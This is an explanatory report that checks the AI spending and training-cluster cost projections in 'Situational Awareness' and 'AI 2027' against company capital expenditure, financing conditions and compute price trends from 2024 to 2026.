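# Testing the Capital Spending in AI Scenarios Against Revenue and Financing

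## What AI scenarios assume about money, and how to test it

An AI scenario is a year-by-year account of how advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. Its author extends present trends to describe what AI systems will be able to do and how companies and governments will respond. Many scenarios also estimate the chips, electricity and money that the systems will need. These estimates are so large that it is reasonable to ask whether anyone could raise the money.

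Two well-known scenarios have worldwide AI spending reaching about a trillion dollars in 2027. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to match human researchers by about 2027 and then to speed up AI research. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and become far more capable than any human by the end of that year.

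### Why the dates depend on money

AI companies spend money on chips, which they use to train models and then to run them for customers and for their own researchers. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, and running a trained model is called inference. Models trained with more computing power, or compute, have generally been more capable.

Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip AI companies used most widely in 2024, so a newer chip with six times the performance counts as six. A training cluster is the connected set of chips on which a company trains one model, and the compute stock is all the AI chips in use at a given time.

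The evidence that compute matters comes largely from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute that goes into a model and its test scores. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, and notes that scaling laws have held across a millionfold range of model sizes. It cautions that these laws are observed regularities and could break down at sizes nobody has tried. The laws also predict test scores, not value to customers. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. Better algorithms also contribute to progress, so if spending fell, progress would probably slow but not stop.

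*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement to *AI 2027* on computing power, estimates how many chips OpenBrain uses for the model it trains between April 2026 and March 2027. It starts from a world stock of 38 million H100-equivalents, gives OpenBrain 14% of it, and assigns 36% of that share to training, which comes to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for one model. If companies buy fewer chips, the world stock is smaller, and OpenBrain must train a smaller model or take longer.

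Neither author, however, starts from the money. Dean estimates how many chips the industry can make from the expected growth of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. Production grows by 1.65 times a year and chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so the compute stock grows by about 2.25 times a year. Dean then calculates spending by multiplying the number of chips by a cost per chip. Revenue does not limit the total number of chips, but it does affect how Dean divides them among companies. Meta's share falls, for example, because its AI revenue lags.

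Money plays a larger part in Aschenbrenner's scenario. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, his essay's chapter on spending, he argues that companies will invest as long as they expect a return, and that each tenfold increase in investment had so far paid off. He wrote in 2024 that willingness to spend did not seem to be the binding constraint, and he was more worried about power, land and building permits.

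Both scenarios therefore assume the financing and mostly analyze physical limits, which may well be the easier part. Bengio and colleagues judge that chip production is unlikely to stop the growth of the largest models before 2030 if investment continues, but they call doubt about continued investment a major reason why capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. They present four paths to 2030 drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), two of which allow for weaker investment. In one, progress stalls, and a sharp drop in investment is a possible cause. In the other, progress slows as investors see lower returns.

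Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because authors borrow from one another. The *Compute Forecast* in Europe 2031, a later scenario, draws heavily on the AI 2027 projections.

### Who pays whom

Three kinds of company account for most of the spending. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta. Some analysts also include Oracle. Most hyperscalers earn a lot from older businesses such as advertising, retail and software. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that rent out AI chips, which they buy mostly with borrowed money. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most advanced models and mostly rent their computing power from hyperscalers and neoclouds.

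Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) sets out who pays whom. A bank that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, may pay Anthropic directly or buy through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Sales through these cloud accounts made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic in turn pays the same three companies for computing power, and they pay chipmakers, builders and electricity suppliers.

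Money also flows to the lab. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, so the same dollar can appear as Google's investment, then as Anthropic's spending, then as Google's revenue. Anthropic also gets some of its chips through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. This company raises debt, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom provides a backstop, a promise to cover the debt if the borrower cannot.

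### The financial terms, with one invented company

Suppose a cloud company called Northfield collects $100 billion from customers in a year and pays $60 billion for wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs. The remaining $40 billion is its operating cash flow. In the same year, Northfield spends $70 billion on chips, servers and data centres. Spending on things that last for years, like these, is called capital expenditure, or capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so Northfield's is minus $30 billion.

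Northfield may still report a profit. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life, so if the $70 billion of equipment is expected to last five years, only $14 billion counts as a cost this year. Leaving aside older equipment and interest, Northfield earns a $26 billion profit in a year when it runs $30 billion short of cash. Cash is therefore a better first guide than profit to whether a company can pay for a building programme.

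Northfield fills the gap with $10 billion from savings and $15 billion from selling bonds. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Northfield receives the money now, pays interest every year and returns the full sum on a fixed date. If US government bonds of the same length pay 4% and Northfield has to pay 5%, its credit spread is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. The spread is the extra interest lenders want for the risk that Northfield will fail to pay. If it later widens to 300 basis points, the interest on the old bonds stays the same, but borrowing another $15 billion would cost $1.05 billion a year instead of $750 million. A wider spread therefore does the most harm to companies that must keep borrowing.

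The last $5 billion comes from private credit, meaning an investment fund or insurer lends directly to the company on negotiated terms. Such loans rarely trade, so outsiders have no daily price to show whether lenders are becoming nervous.

Two more terms describe the future, and both can mislead. The first is the run rate, which here is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Northfield took in $30 billion in its latest quarter, a run rate of $120 billion a year, although its actual revenue for the year was $100 billion. The difference is much bigger for a fast-growing company. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a run rate of about $46 billion based on the second quarter alone. Both numbers are correct. The run rate is the better guide to the present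 pace, but it doesn't measure money received, and it will match the coming year's revenue only if customers keep spending as they did in that quarter.

A purchase commitment is a signed obligation to buy or rent capacity in later years. If Northfield agrees to rent $50 billion of computing power over five years starting next January, the deal does not affect this year's capex or free cash flow, but Northfield will pay about $10 billion a year once the rental starts. Labs sign such contracts because they must book much of their capacity years before they know how much customers will use (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Some of the agreements are conditional, so the total may overstate what a lab eventually pays. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, while Anthropic's customers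 can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

### Six questions, in order

With these terms in hand, a reader can test the spending in any scenario by asking:

1. What does the figure cover?
2. Is its cost basis sound?
3. Does it match actual spending?
4. Who can pay, and from which source?
5. What revenue would repay it?
6. What happens to the dates if the money falls short?

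The order matters because an early mistake carries into every later answer. The first check is what each figure covers, since figures with similar names can differ several times over. Tarre (2026), in *Gartner sees AI spending hit USD $2.59 trillion in 2026*, reports that the research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $1.43 trillion on "AI infrastructure" in 2026. IDC (2026), a rival firm, forecast $497 billion for the same year under the same label. A scenario that looks modest next to Gartner's figure could look extreme next to IDC's. Coverage can also change within a single work. Aschenbrenner's chapter uses a trillion dollars both for the world's total AI investment in 2027 and for the price of one training cluster around 2030.

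Cost basis is what a scenario counts as the cost of a chip or cluster. Aschenbrenner notes that people often put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $100 million, which is roughly the rent on the chips for the length of the training run. He estimates that building the cluster cost about $500 million, and argues that this is the right measure because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and because a lab also needs the cluster for experiments and failed runs. Dean uses a third measure, total cost of ownership per H100-equivalent, which normally includes running costs such as electricity. The two scenarios' trillion-dollar figures for 2027 may therefore not cover quite the same costs.

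Both scenarios can be compared with actual spending because they contain figures for years that have now passed or nearly passed. A good match is evidence that the author read the early trend correctly. It is much weaker evidence about 2028 or 2030, because technology companies paid for the first years of building largely out of their own cash flow, while they and their suppliers now rely increasingly on debt.

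The question of who can pay therefore needs separate treatment. The money could come from companies' own cash, new shares, bonds, private credit, suppliers who finance their customers, or governments, and each source has its own limit. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. He manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt, so he has an interest in the matter. Even in his fairly hopeful forecast, the largest companies need outside money for several years.

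Revenue is the hardest part to test from outside because the argument is circular. Strong AI systems would earn the revenue that pays for the chips, and the chips make the systems strong. Dean acknowledges that the revenue projections depend far more on the rapid progress in *AI 2027* than the chip production estimates do. Anyone who doubts that progress should also doubt the revenue, and with it the companies' reason for buying the chips. Turning a shortfall into a delay makes sense only after testing the revenue, since the length of the delay depends on how much money is missing and in which year.

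### Three findings that people often confuse

Reports of trouble in AI finance often conflate three claims: that companies cannot raise the money, that they can raise it only at a higher price, and that they can raise it but will not earn it back. Northfield's $30 billion gap illustrates the difference. If no investor will cover the gap on any terms Northfield could meet, it has to cut its building programme this year. If lenders will cover it but want 9% interest instead of 5%, Northfield builds only the data centres that it expects to earn more than 9%. If lenders charge 5% and Northfield builds everything but too few customers come, the data centres still exist and the models still train on schedule, but somebody takes a loss afterwards.

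In late 2026, AI companies could mostly still borrow, but at a higher price. Investors have been selling AI shares and bonds since October. *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis published by CNA (December 2026), found that over three months the spread on bonds of data-centre projects had widened by a median of 118 basis points, against 18 for the major cloud companies. Yet AI-related borrowing in 2026 had already passed $500 billion. For some borrowers, a high price comes close to a refusal. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular assets, yielded around 17.5%, and the company said it planned to avoid more borrowing of that kind at such rates through 2027. But it expected to pay only 7% to 7.5% on a new loan secured by Nvidia chips.

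The chance of getting the money back can differ for lenders and shareholders. Amazon could repay its bondholders out of its other earnings even if its AI data centres made nothing, and its shareholders would bear the loss. Brill sees building ahead of demand as the central credit risk, whether or not the hyperscalers can meet their obligations. Weak demand could also hurt lenders to a neocloud that has no other earnings.

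Aschenbrenner points out that telecommunications companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001, and that British railway investment in the 1840s added up to about 40% of a year's national output. These cases are good evidence that investors can supply enormous sums for a new technology, but not that they will profit, since many of those who backed the railways and the telecoms boom lost heavily. The track and fibre-optic cable still remained in use. Similarly, a scenario's dates for the next year or two could hold even if its investors lose money, but the later dates would be in doubt, because the companies would have to go back to those investors for the next, larger round.

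## Comparing the scenarios' spending with actual spending, 2024–2026

Listed companies report their spending on buildings and equipment every quarter, so readers can already check part of each scenario. The comparison is indirect because Aschenbrenner and Dean both estimate the whole world's annual spending on AI, while company accounts show one company's spending for all purposes, which for Amazon includes warehouses and trucks.

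### The two forecasts

Both authors' tables give worldwide AI spending per year. Aschenbrenner's covers only even years, so the 2025 figure below is the one implied by his assumed growth rate, and the 2027 figure comes from his text.

| Year | Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | *AI 2027* (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | $270 billion |
| 2025 | $300 billion (implied) | $400 billion |
| 2026 | $500 billion | $600 billion |
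| 2027 | over $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | – |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | – |

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated AI investment in 2024 from Nvidia's sales and company budgets. Nvidia was about to reach data-centre sales of $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year, and close to half of data-centre spending goes on things other than chips. The big technology companies were on course to raise their combined capex by $50 billion to $100 billion in a year because of AI. He settled on a range of $100 billion to $200 billion and used the midpoint, $150 billion, in his table. He then assumed that investment would double every year, which is slower than the threefold annual growth he expected for the largest training clusters. Exact doubling would give $600 billion in 2026 and $2.4 trillion in 2028, and he rounded these down a little. As a check, he cited a forecast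 by the chipmaker AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which he took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending.

Dean's totals for AI data centres worldwide depend only slightly on the story told in *AI 2027*. The story affects only the 2027 total, for which Dean makes chips a little more efficient because AI systems help to design them. Dean's figures for the leading company do assume the story's rapid progress. They put its compute bill at $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. These figures are one company's yearly cost of using chips, most of them rented, so they can be compared with OpenAI's compute bills. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that the company's compute bill for 2026 was $50 billion, three times the figure for the year before. That makes about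 $17 billion for 2025, very close to Dean's figure, while the $50 billion for 2026 is somewhat more than Dean expected.

The two scenarios' figures for 2024 differ by $120 billion, although Aschenbrenner wrote halfway through that year and Dean after it had ended. Nobody publishes a total for AI spending, so even past spending has to be estimated.

### Rebuilding the arithmetic in *AI 2027*

Dean's total for each year should roughly equal the number of chips the industry produces multiplied by the cost per chip, but the total is higher in every year.

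| Year | Chips produced (H100-equivalents) | Cost per H100-equivalent | Chips × cost | Total in Dean's table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | $50,000 | $100 billion | $110 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 5 million | $40,000 | $200 billion | $270 billion | $70 billion |
| 2025 | 11 million | $25,000 | $275 billion | $400 billion | $125 billion |
| 2026 | 25 million | $20,000 | $500 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion |
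| 2027 | 60 million | $15,000 | $900 billion | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

Rounding cannot explain the gap for 2025, because even 11.5 million chips at $27,500 each would cost only $316 billion. The difference between the columns is probably the cost of buildings and power equipment. Dean calls the cost per chip "total cost of ownership", but the note that appears to belong to that row covers only computing hardware such as servers and networking. The note that appears to belong to the row of totals also includes data-centre infrastructure such as cooling and energy.

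The size of the difference is still odd. Infrastructure would fall from 31% of the total in 2025 to 17% in 2026 and 10% in 2027, and Dean's text does not explain why its share should shrink so quickly. There is no sign of such a fall in actual spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If infrastructure also took 35% of the total in Dean's table, the same chips would bring the total to about $770 billion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027. Dean's chip numbers therefore seem to require more spending than the table's totals, at least from 2026.

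### What the companies spent

Charles Fitzgerald has tracked the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft on his blog, Platformonomics, for ten years. His totals include finance leases, under which a company receives equipment now and pays for it over its useful life. *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) put the four companies' total at $251 billion in 2024, up 62% from 2023. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* put it at $416 billion in 2025, up another 66%. Each company's 2024 figure below is calculated from its 2025 spending and growth rate. The 2026 columns show guidance, the spending a company tells investors to expect.

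| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as of January | 2026, as of July | 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 251 | 416 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Alphabet and Meta also raised their plans in the spring with their first-quarter results, Alphabet to $180–190 billion and Meta to $125–145 billion, according to the financial-data company FactSet (2026). In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range, but Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, which lowered the top of the combined range from $745 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, so the cut is not evidence that money was running short.

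The 2026 total is still partly a forecast. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, including a record $210 billion in the third quarter. To meet their guidance, they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third. Alphabet, however, would have to increase its spending from $51 billion in the third quarter to at least $63 billion in the fourth.

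More dollars do not always buy more computing power. About $25 billion of the $175 billion that Microsoft planned in July reflected higher component prices, according to Software Strategies Blog. A scenario could therefore match actual spending but overestimate the number of chips bought. Dean assumes that the cost of an H100-equivalent falls by a fifth in 2026.

### Why published totals differ

Other counts for the same years can differ widely. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts 2025 spending by five companies, including Oracle, at $381 billion, which is less than Platformonomics' total for four. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts spending by the same five at nearly $500 billion.

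Microsoft accounts for much of the gap. Wachter and Wachter give $65 billion for its fiscal year, which ended in June 2025, while Platformonomics gives $118 billion for the calendar year, including $29 billion of finance leases. When spending grows this fast, moving the twelve-month window by half a year changes the total a lot. Epoch AI used the companies' regulatory filings to apply one definition to all of them, adding cash payments for property and equipment to the value of assets newly acquired under finance leases. This measure suits a comparison with a scenario's chip numbers, because a leased server works as well as a purchased one. A test of whether a company can pay its bills should exclude new leases, as Epoch AI does elsewhere, because the company pays little cash when it signs them.

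The 2026 numbers largely agree once they cover the same companies. Oracle made little difference in the early years, when Wachter and Wachter put its spending at $7 billion (2024) and $21 billion (2025), but they use a forecast of $65 billion for 2026. Adding that to the October guidance brings the total to $785–805 billion, in line with the analysts' consensus of $794 billion cited in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

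Some spending is missing from all of these counts. Meta has agreed to invest 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from 2028 and 2029. Most of the construction cost will therefore never appear in Meta's capex.

A share of GDP can also mislead when worldwide investment is divided by American output. Aschenbrenner does this when he describes $1 trillion a year as about 3% of GDP. Wachter and Wachter similarly divide the five companies' global capex by US GDP and get 2.4% for 2026. Goldman Sachs counts only AI investment located in the United States and gets 1.8%.

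### From company capex to world AI spending

Comparing the companies' totals with the scenarios requires subtracting the companies' non-AI spending and adding everyone else's spending on AI.

A simple way to estimate AI spending is to subtract what the companies spent in 2022, before the boom. Goldman Sachs does this because its analysts think nearly all of the increase since then has gone to AI. Wachter and Wachter put the 2022 figure at $155 billion for the five companies, and spending was about the same in 2023. Adding Oracle to Platformonomics' totals and subtracting $155 billion leaves about $103 billion for 2024 and $282 billion for 2025. The same calculation with the October guidance leaves about $640 billion for 2026.

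The method is weakest for 2024. Dean estimates that the four companies spent $100 billion on AI servers alone that year, which would leave almost nothing in the method's estimate for the buildings that house them. The estimate is too low because the companies were cutting other capex to make room for AI, as Aschenbrenner noted at the time, so their ordinary spending was below its 2022 level. If servers made up 65% of AI spending, as they recently did of Alphabet's technical investment, the four companies spent about $154 billion on AI in 2024.

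A second estimate for 2026 comes from the research firm CreditSights, which expected about 75% of the hyperscalers' capex to go to AI. Silicon Canals calculates that this would be roughly $540 billion for the big four. That is lower than the figure from subtraction, partly because it leaves out Oracle.

Spending outside the five hyperscalers is harder to count. Wachter and Wachter find $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025 at xAI and four neoclouds, including CoreWeave. They argue that adding this to the hyperscalers' capex does not double-count, because a hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud records the rent as an operating expense, not capex. Their list is far from complete, since China alone has several large buyers. Chip ownership allows a broader estimate. The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according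 to Epoch AI. If others spent in proportion to what they own, worldwide AI spending in 2025 was about $400 billion. This is probably somewhat high, because the hyperscalers' rising share means they were buying more than 71% of new chips. The same calculation for 2024, starting from the $154 billion, gives about $220–245 billion.

Goldman Sachs makes the most complete count for 2026. It adds other listed companies, private companies and foreign ones, and arrives at about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Its checks against the profits of companies supplying the build-out, and against government and trade statistics, gave similar totals. But its definition is wider than Dean's, which covers only data centres. Goldman includes Korean companies with a stake in AI, which are probably memory-chip makers spending on factories.

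| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, all capex | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |
| World, AI only (estimated) | 120–245 | 320–400 | 640–1,000 |
| Aschenbrenner | 150 | 300 (implied) | 500 |
| *AI 2027* | 270 | 400 | 600 |

The low ends for 2024 and 2025 use subtraction and count only xAI and the four neoclouds as outsiders. The high ends for those years use the chip-ownership shares. For 2026, the low end counts only the five hyperscalers, and the high end is Goldman Sachs's total.

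Without any adjustment, *AI 2027* nearly matches actual spending for 2025, at $400 billion against $416 billion. This is partly luck, because the four companies' non-AI spending is about as large as everyone else's AI spending. After adjustment, its 2025 figure is at the top of the plausible range, and its 2024 figure is above the range for that year. Aschenbrenner's $150 billion for 2024 is plausible, and his path for 2025 is a little low.

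The conclusion for 2026 does not depend much on the method. The $640 billion estimate covers only the five hyperscalers and is already higher than both scenarios' figures. CreditSights' share gives the lowest estimate, $540 billion for four companies, which alone exceeds Aschenbrenner's forecast. On Goldman Sachs's count, the world is spending in 2026 what both scenarios expected in 2027. Neither scenario overestimated AI spending so far, and both probably underestimated it.

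### How professional forecasters did

Wall Street analysts, forecasting a year ahead or less, also guessed too low. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average estimates implied that capex would grow by about 20%, but Goldman Sachs notes that it grew by more than 50% both times. Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can’t keep up with cloud demand* reported that in early 2025 expectations for that year had just risen to about $315 billion, before Amazon had published its plans. The four companies spent $416 billion that year.

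Analysts underestimated spending for 2026 by even more. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* cites a consensus of $667 billion after the winter earnings reports, up $127 billion in a few weeks. That puts the January consensus at $540 billion, which implied growth of about 31%. By August the consensus was $794 billion, nearly double the 2025 total. An analyst quoted in Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* called the first estimates for 2026 "laughably low".

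The companies' own plans were also too low. In early 2025 the four announced about $320 billion of spending for the year, and Dean based the 2025 server estimates on those announcements. Actual spending was 30% higher. FactSet finds that analysts' estimates have mostly followed company guidance upwards, so the consensus and the guidance are nearly a single piece of evidence for judging a scenario.

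The record is a good reason not to reject a scenario merely because it is above the consensus, but it is weak grounds for adding 30% to every future estimate. All of these misses come from one boom, and the same companies have slowed their spending before. Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut capex in 2023. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up planned leases and told investors that growth would ease, then reversed course a quarter later. Forecasters who have come to expect spending to exceed estimates could easily miss the next slowdown, particularly now that investors are selling AI shares and debt.

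### Spending on schedule, capabilities behind

In mid-2025, Aschenbrenner's path seemed to closely match the four companies' plans. It implied $300 billion of AI spending for the year, and they had announced $320 billion of capital spending. The match was weaker than it looked because the companies' figure included spending on things other than AI, and they later spent far more than they had announced.

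The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario more formally in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Growth in compute was mostly on pace, and the leading company's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the overall figure to 75%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concern compute. The project preferred to average by category because most of its uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI system.

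Progress lagged the scenario most on the measures closest to AI capabilities. The scenario had AI systems solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best system solved 74.5%. The project also concluded that AI was speeding up research much less than the scenario assumed, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the outset. It suspects, though it is very unsure, that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The scenario's own authors did this grading and have an interest in the result, though it is not very flattering to them. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, whereas in the scenario it happens entirely within 2027.

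Spending can therefore match a scenario even if AI systems fall behind it. One reason is that the totals count all AI chips, including those used to recommend videos or run chatbots for businesses. Frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. *AI 2027* assumes that the leading company's share of the world's AI compute will grow from about 5% in 2024 to around 20% by the end of 2027. Comparing total spending does not test this assumption, but OpenAI's plans are at least consistent with it. The company expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, and Dean puts the leading company at about 10 gigawatts that December.

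Actual spending mainly changes the starting point for later years. Aschenbrenner's path from $500 billion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2028 requires spending to double twice. Reaching $2 trillion from Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion requires growth of only about 41% a year, and from the low estimate of $640 billion about 77%. His last step, from $2 trillion in 2028 to $8 trillion in 2030, still requires spending to double twice. It would raise annual AI spending by $6 trillion, compared with an increase of less than $1 trillion between 2024 and 2026.

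## Checking the cost of a trillion-dollar training cluster

The largest single purchase in Aschenbrenner's scenario is a training cluster costing $1 trillion or more around 2030. He calls the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but he shows his steps, so anyone can repeat it with newer prices.

### How Aschenbrenner reaches $1 trillion

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022. Outside analysts thought it had about 25,000 A100s, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. An H100 is two to three times as powerful, so the cluster was equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

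He prices it in two ways. Renting 25,000 chips at $1 an hour each would cost about $440 million over two years and $660 million over three. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, and chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, with the rest going on networking, buildings, cooling and power, so the whole cluster would cost about $500 million. The two results agree, which is some evidence that the prices are right, but not that the number of chips is right, because both start from the same outside estimate of 25,000.

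Aschenbrenner then assumes that the largest cluster grows about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, it would grow 10,000-fold over the eight years to 2030, from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 million. The last column below compares his projection with the largest sites that Epoch AI has tracked or expects.

| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Largest sites, according to Epoch AI |
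|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 0.1 GW | 100,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.5 million |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | two planned sites of 5 million each |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | – |

The figures for 2024 and the planned sites come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the 2026 figure comes from a page that Epoch AI updated in November. So far, the largest sites have matched or slightly exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. However, a company can use one site for many jobs at once, so a site is not the same as a training cluster.

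### What the price depends on

At 2024 prices the 2030 cluster would cost far more than $1 trillion. A hundred million H100s at $25,000 each cost $2.5 trillion, and doubling that for everything else gives $5 trillion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Aschenbrenner gets down to about $1 trillion by assuming that computing power per dollar improves by 35% a year. Over the six years from 2024 to 2030 that makes computing power six times cheaper. Small changes in the rate make a big difference:

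| Yearly gain in computing power per dollar | Times cheaper after six years | Cost of the 2030 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $5 trillion |
| 20% | 3.0 | $1.7 trillion |
| 35% | 6.1 | $0.8 trillion |
| 50% | 11.4 | $0.4 trillion |

The 35% rate was optimistic when Aschenbrenner wrote. He cited data showing less than a tenfold gain over the previous decade, which is at most 26% a year, and he expected progress to slow if anything. At 26%, the cluster would cost about $1.3 trillion. A few months later, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a slightly higher rate, at which the cluster would cost about $1 trillion.

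Prices have since fallen faster than that. Epoch AI now finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The uncertainty range is 36% to 66%, which would put the cluster's cost between $0.2 trillion and $0.8 trillion. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Because the trend depends so heavily on one generation, it may not last until 2030.

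The 49% figure also covers only the chips, while Epoch AI's older series included the cost of the server around each chip. A faster chip does not automatically make buildings and cooling cheaper.

Epoch AI's forecast for a complete site includes these costs. Epoch expects Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin to be finished in September 2027, cost over $100 billion and hold about 5 million H100-equivalents. That is at least $20,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings, compared with the $50,000 that Aschenbrenner's 2024 prices imply. To build 100 million H100-equivalents for $1 trillion, the cost of each has to fall to $10,000. From 2027, computing power per dollar would have to improve by about 26% a year, which is slower than the recent trend for chips.

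The assumed growth in cluster size matters even more than the price. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports an Epoch AI study of 500 large AI systems, which found that their performance doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 would reach about 25 million in 2030. It would cost about $200 billion under Aschenbrenner's price assumptions, and the study's own projection for a leading cluster was also about $200 billion. The largest sites have since grown about 3.2 times a year, the same rate Aschenbrenner assumed, but over little more than two years.

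### Checking the price by power

A large data centre's size is usually measured by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt can power about a million American homes. Aschenbrenner assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so his 2030 cluster needs 100 GW, more than 20% of US electricity production. At $1 trillion, the cluster would cost $10 billion per gigawatt.

Every current estimate is several times higher. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, in a version from December 2026, uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power drawn by the servers and network. Of this, $26 billion pays for the servers and network and $12 billion for construction, including land. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. A year earlier, Epoch AI gave $44 billion per gigawatt drawn by the servers alone. That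 is about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so its estimate has hardly changed.

Other estimates differ partly because they cover different things. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang estimated $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building's shell. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the often-quoted $40 billion to $50 billion covers only IT equipment. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), and thought Nvidia's higher figure reflected more expensive future chips. The assumptions in Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) imply about $44 billion, including $2.5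 billion for new power plants.

Nvidia sells much of this equipment and benefits when investors expect a large market, so its figures are probably at the high end. A 100 GW cluster would still cost about $3 trillion by the lowest estimates, and $5 trillion to $6 trillion by Huang's. Construction would cost about $1 trillion at Epoch AI's rates, excluding chips.

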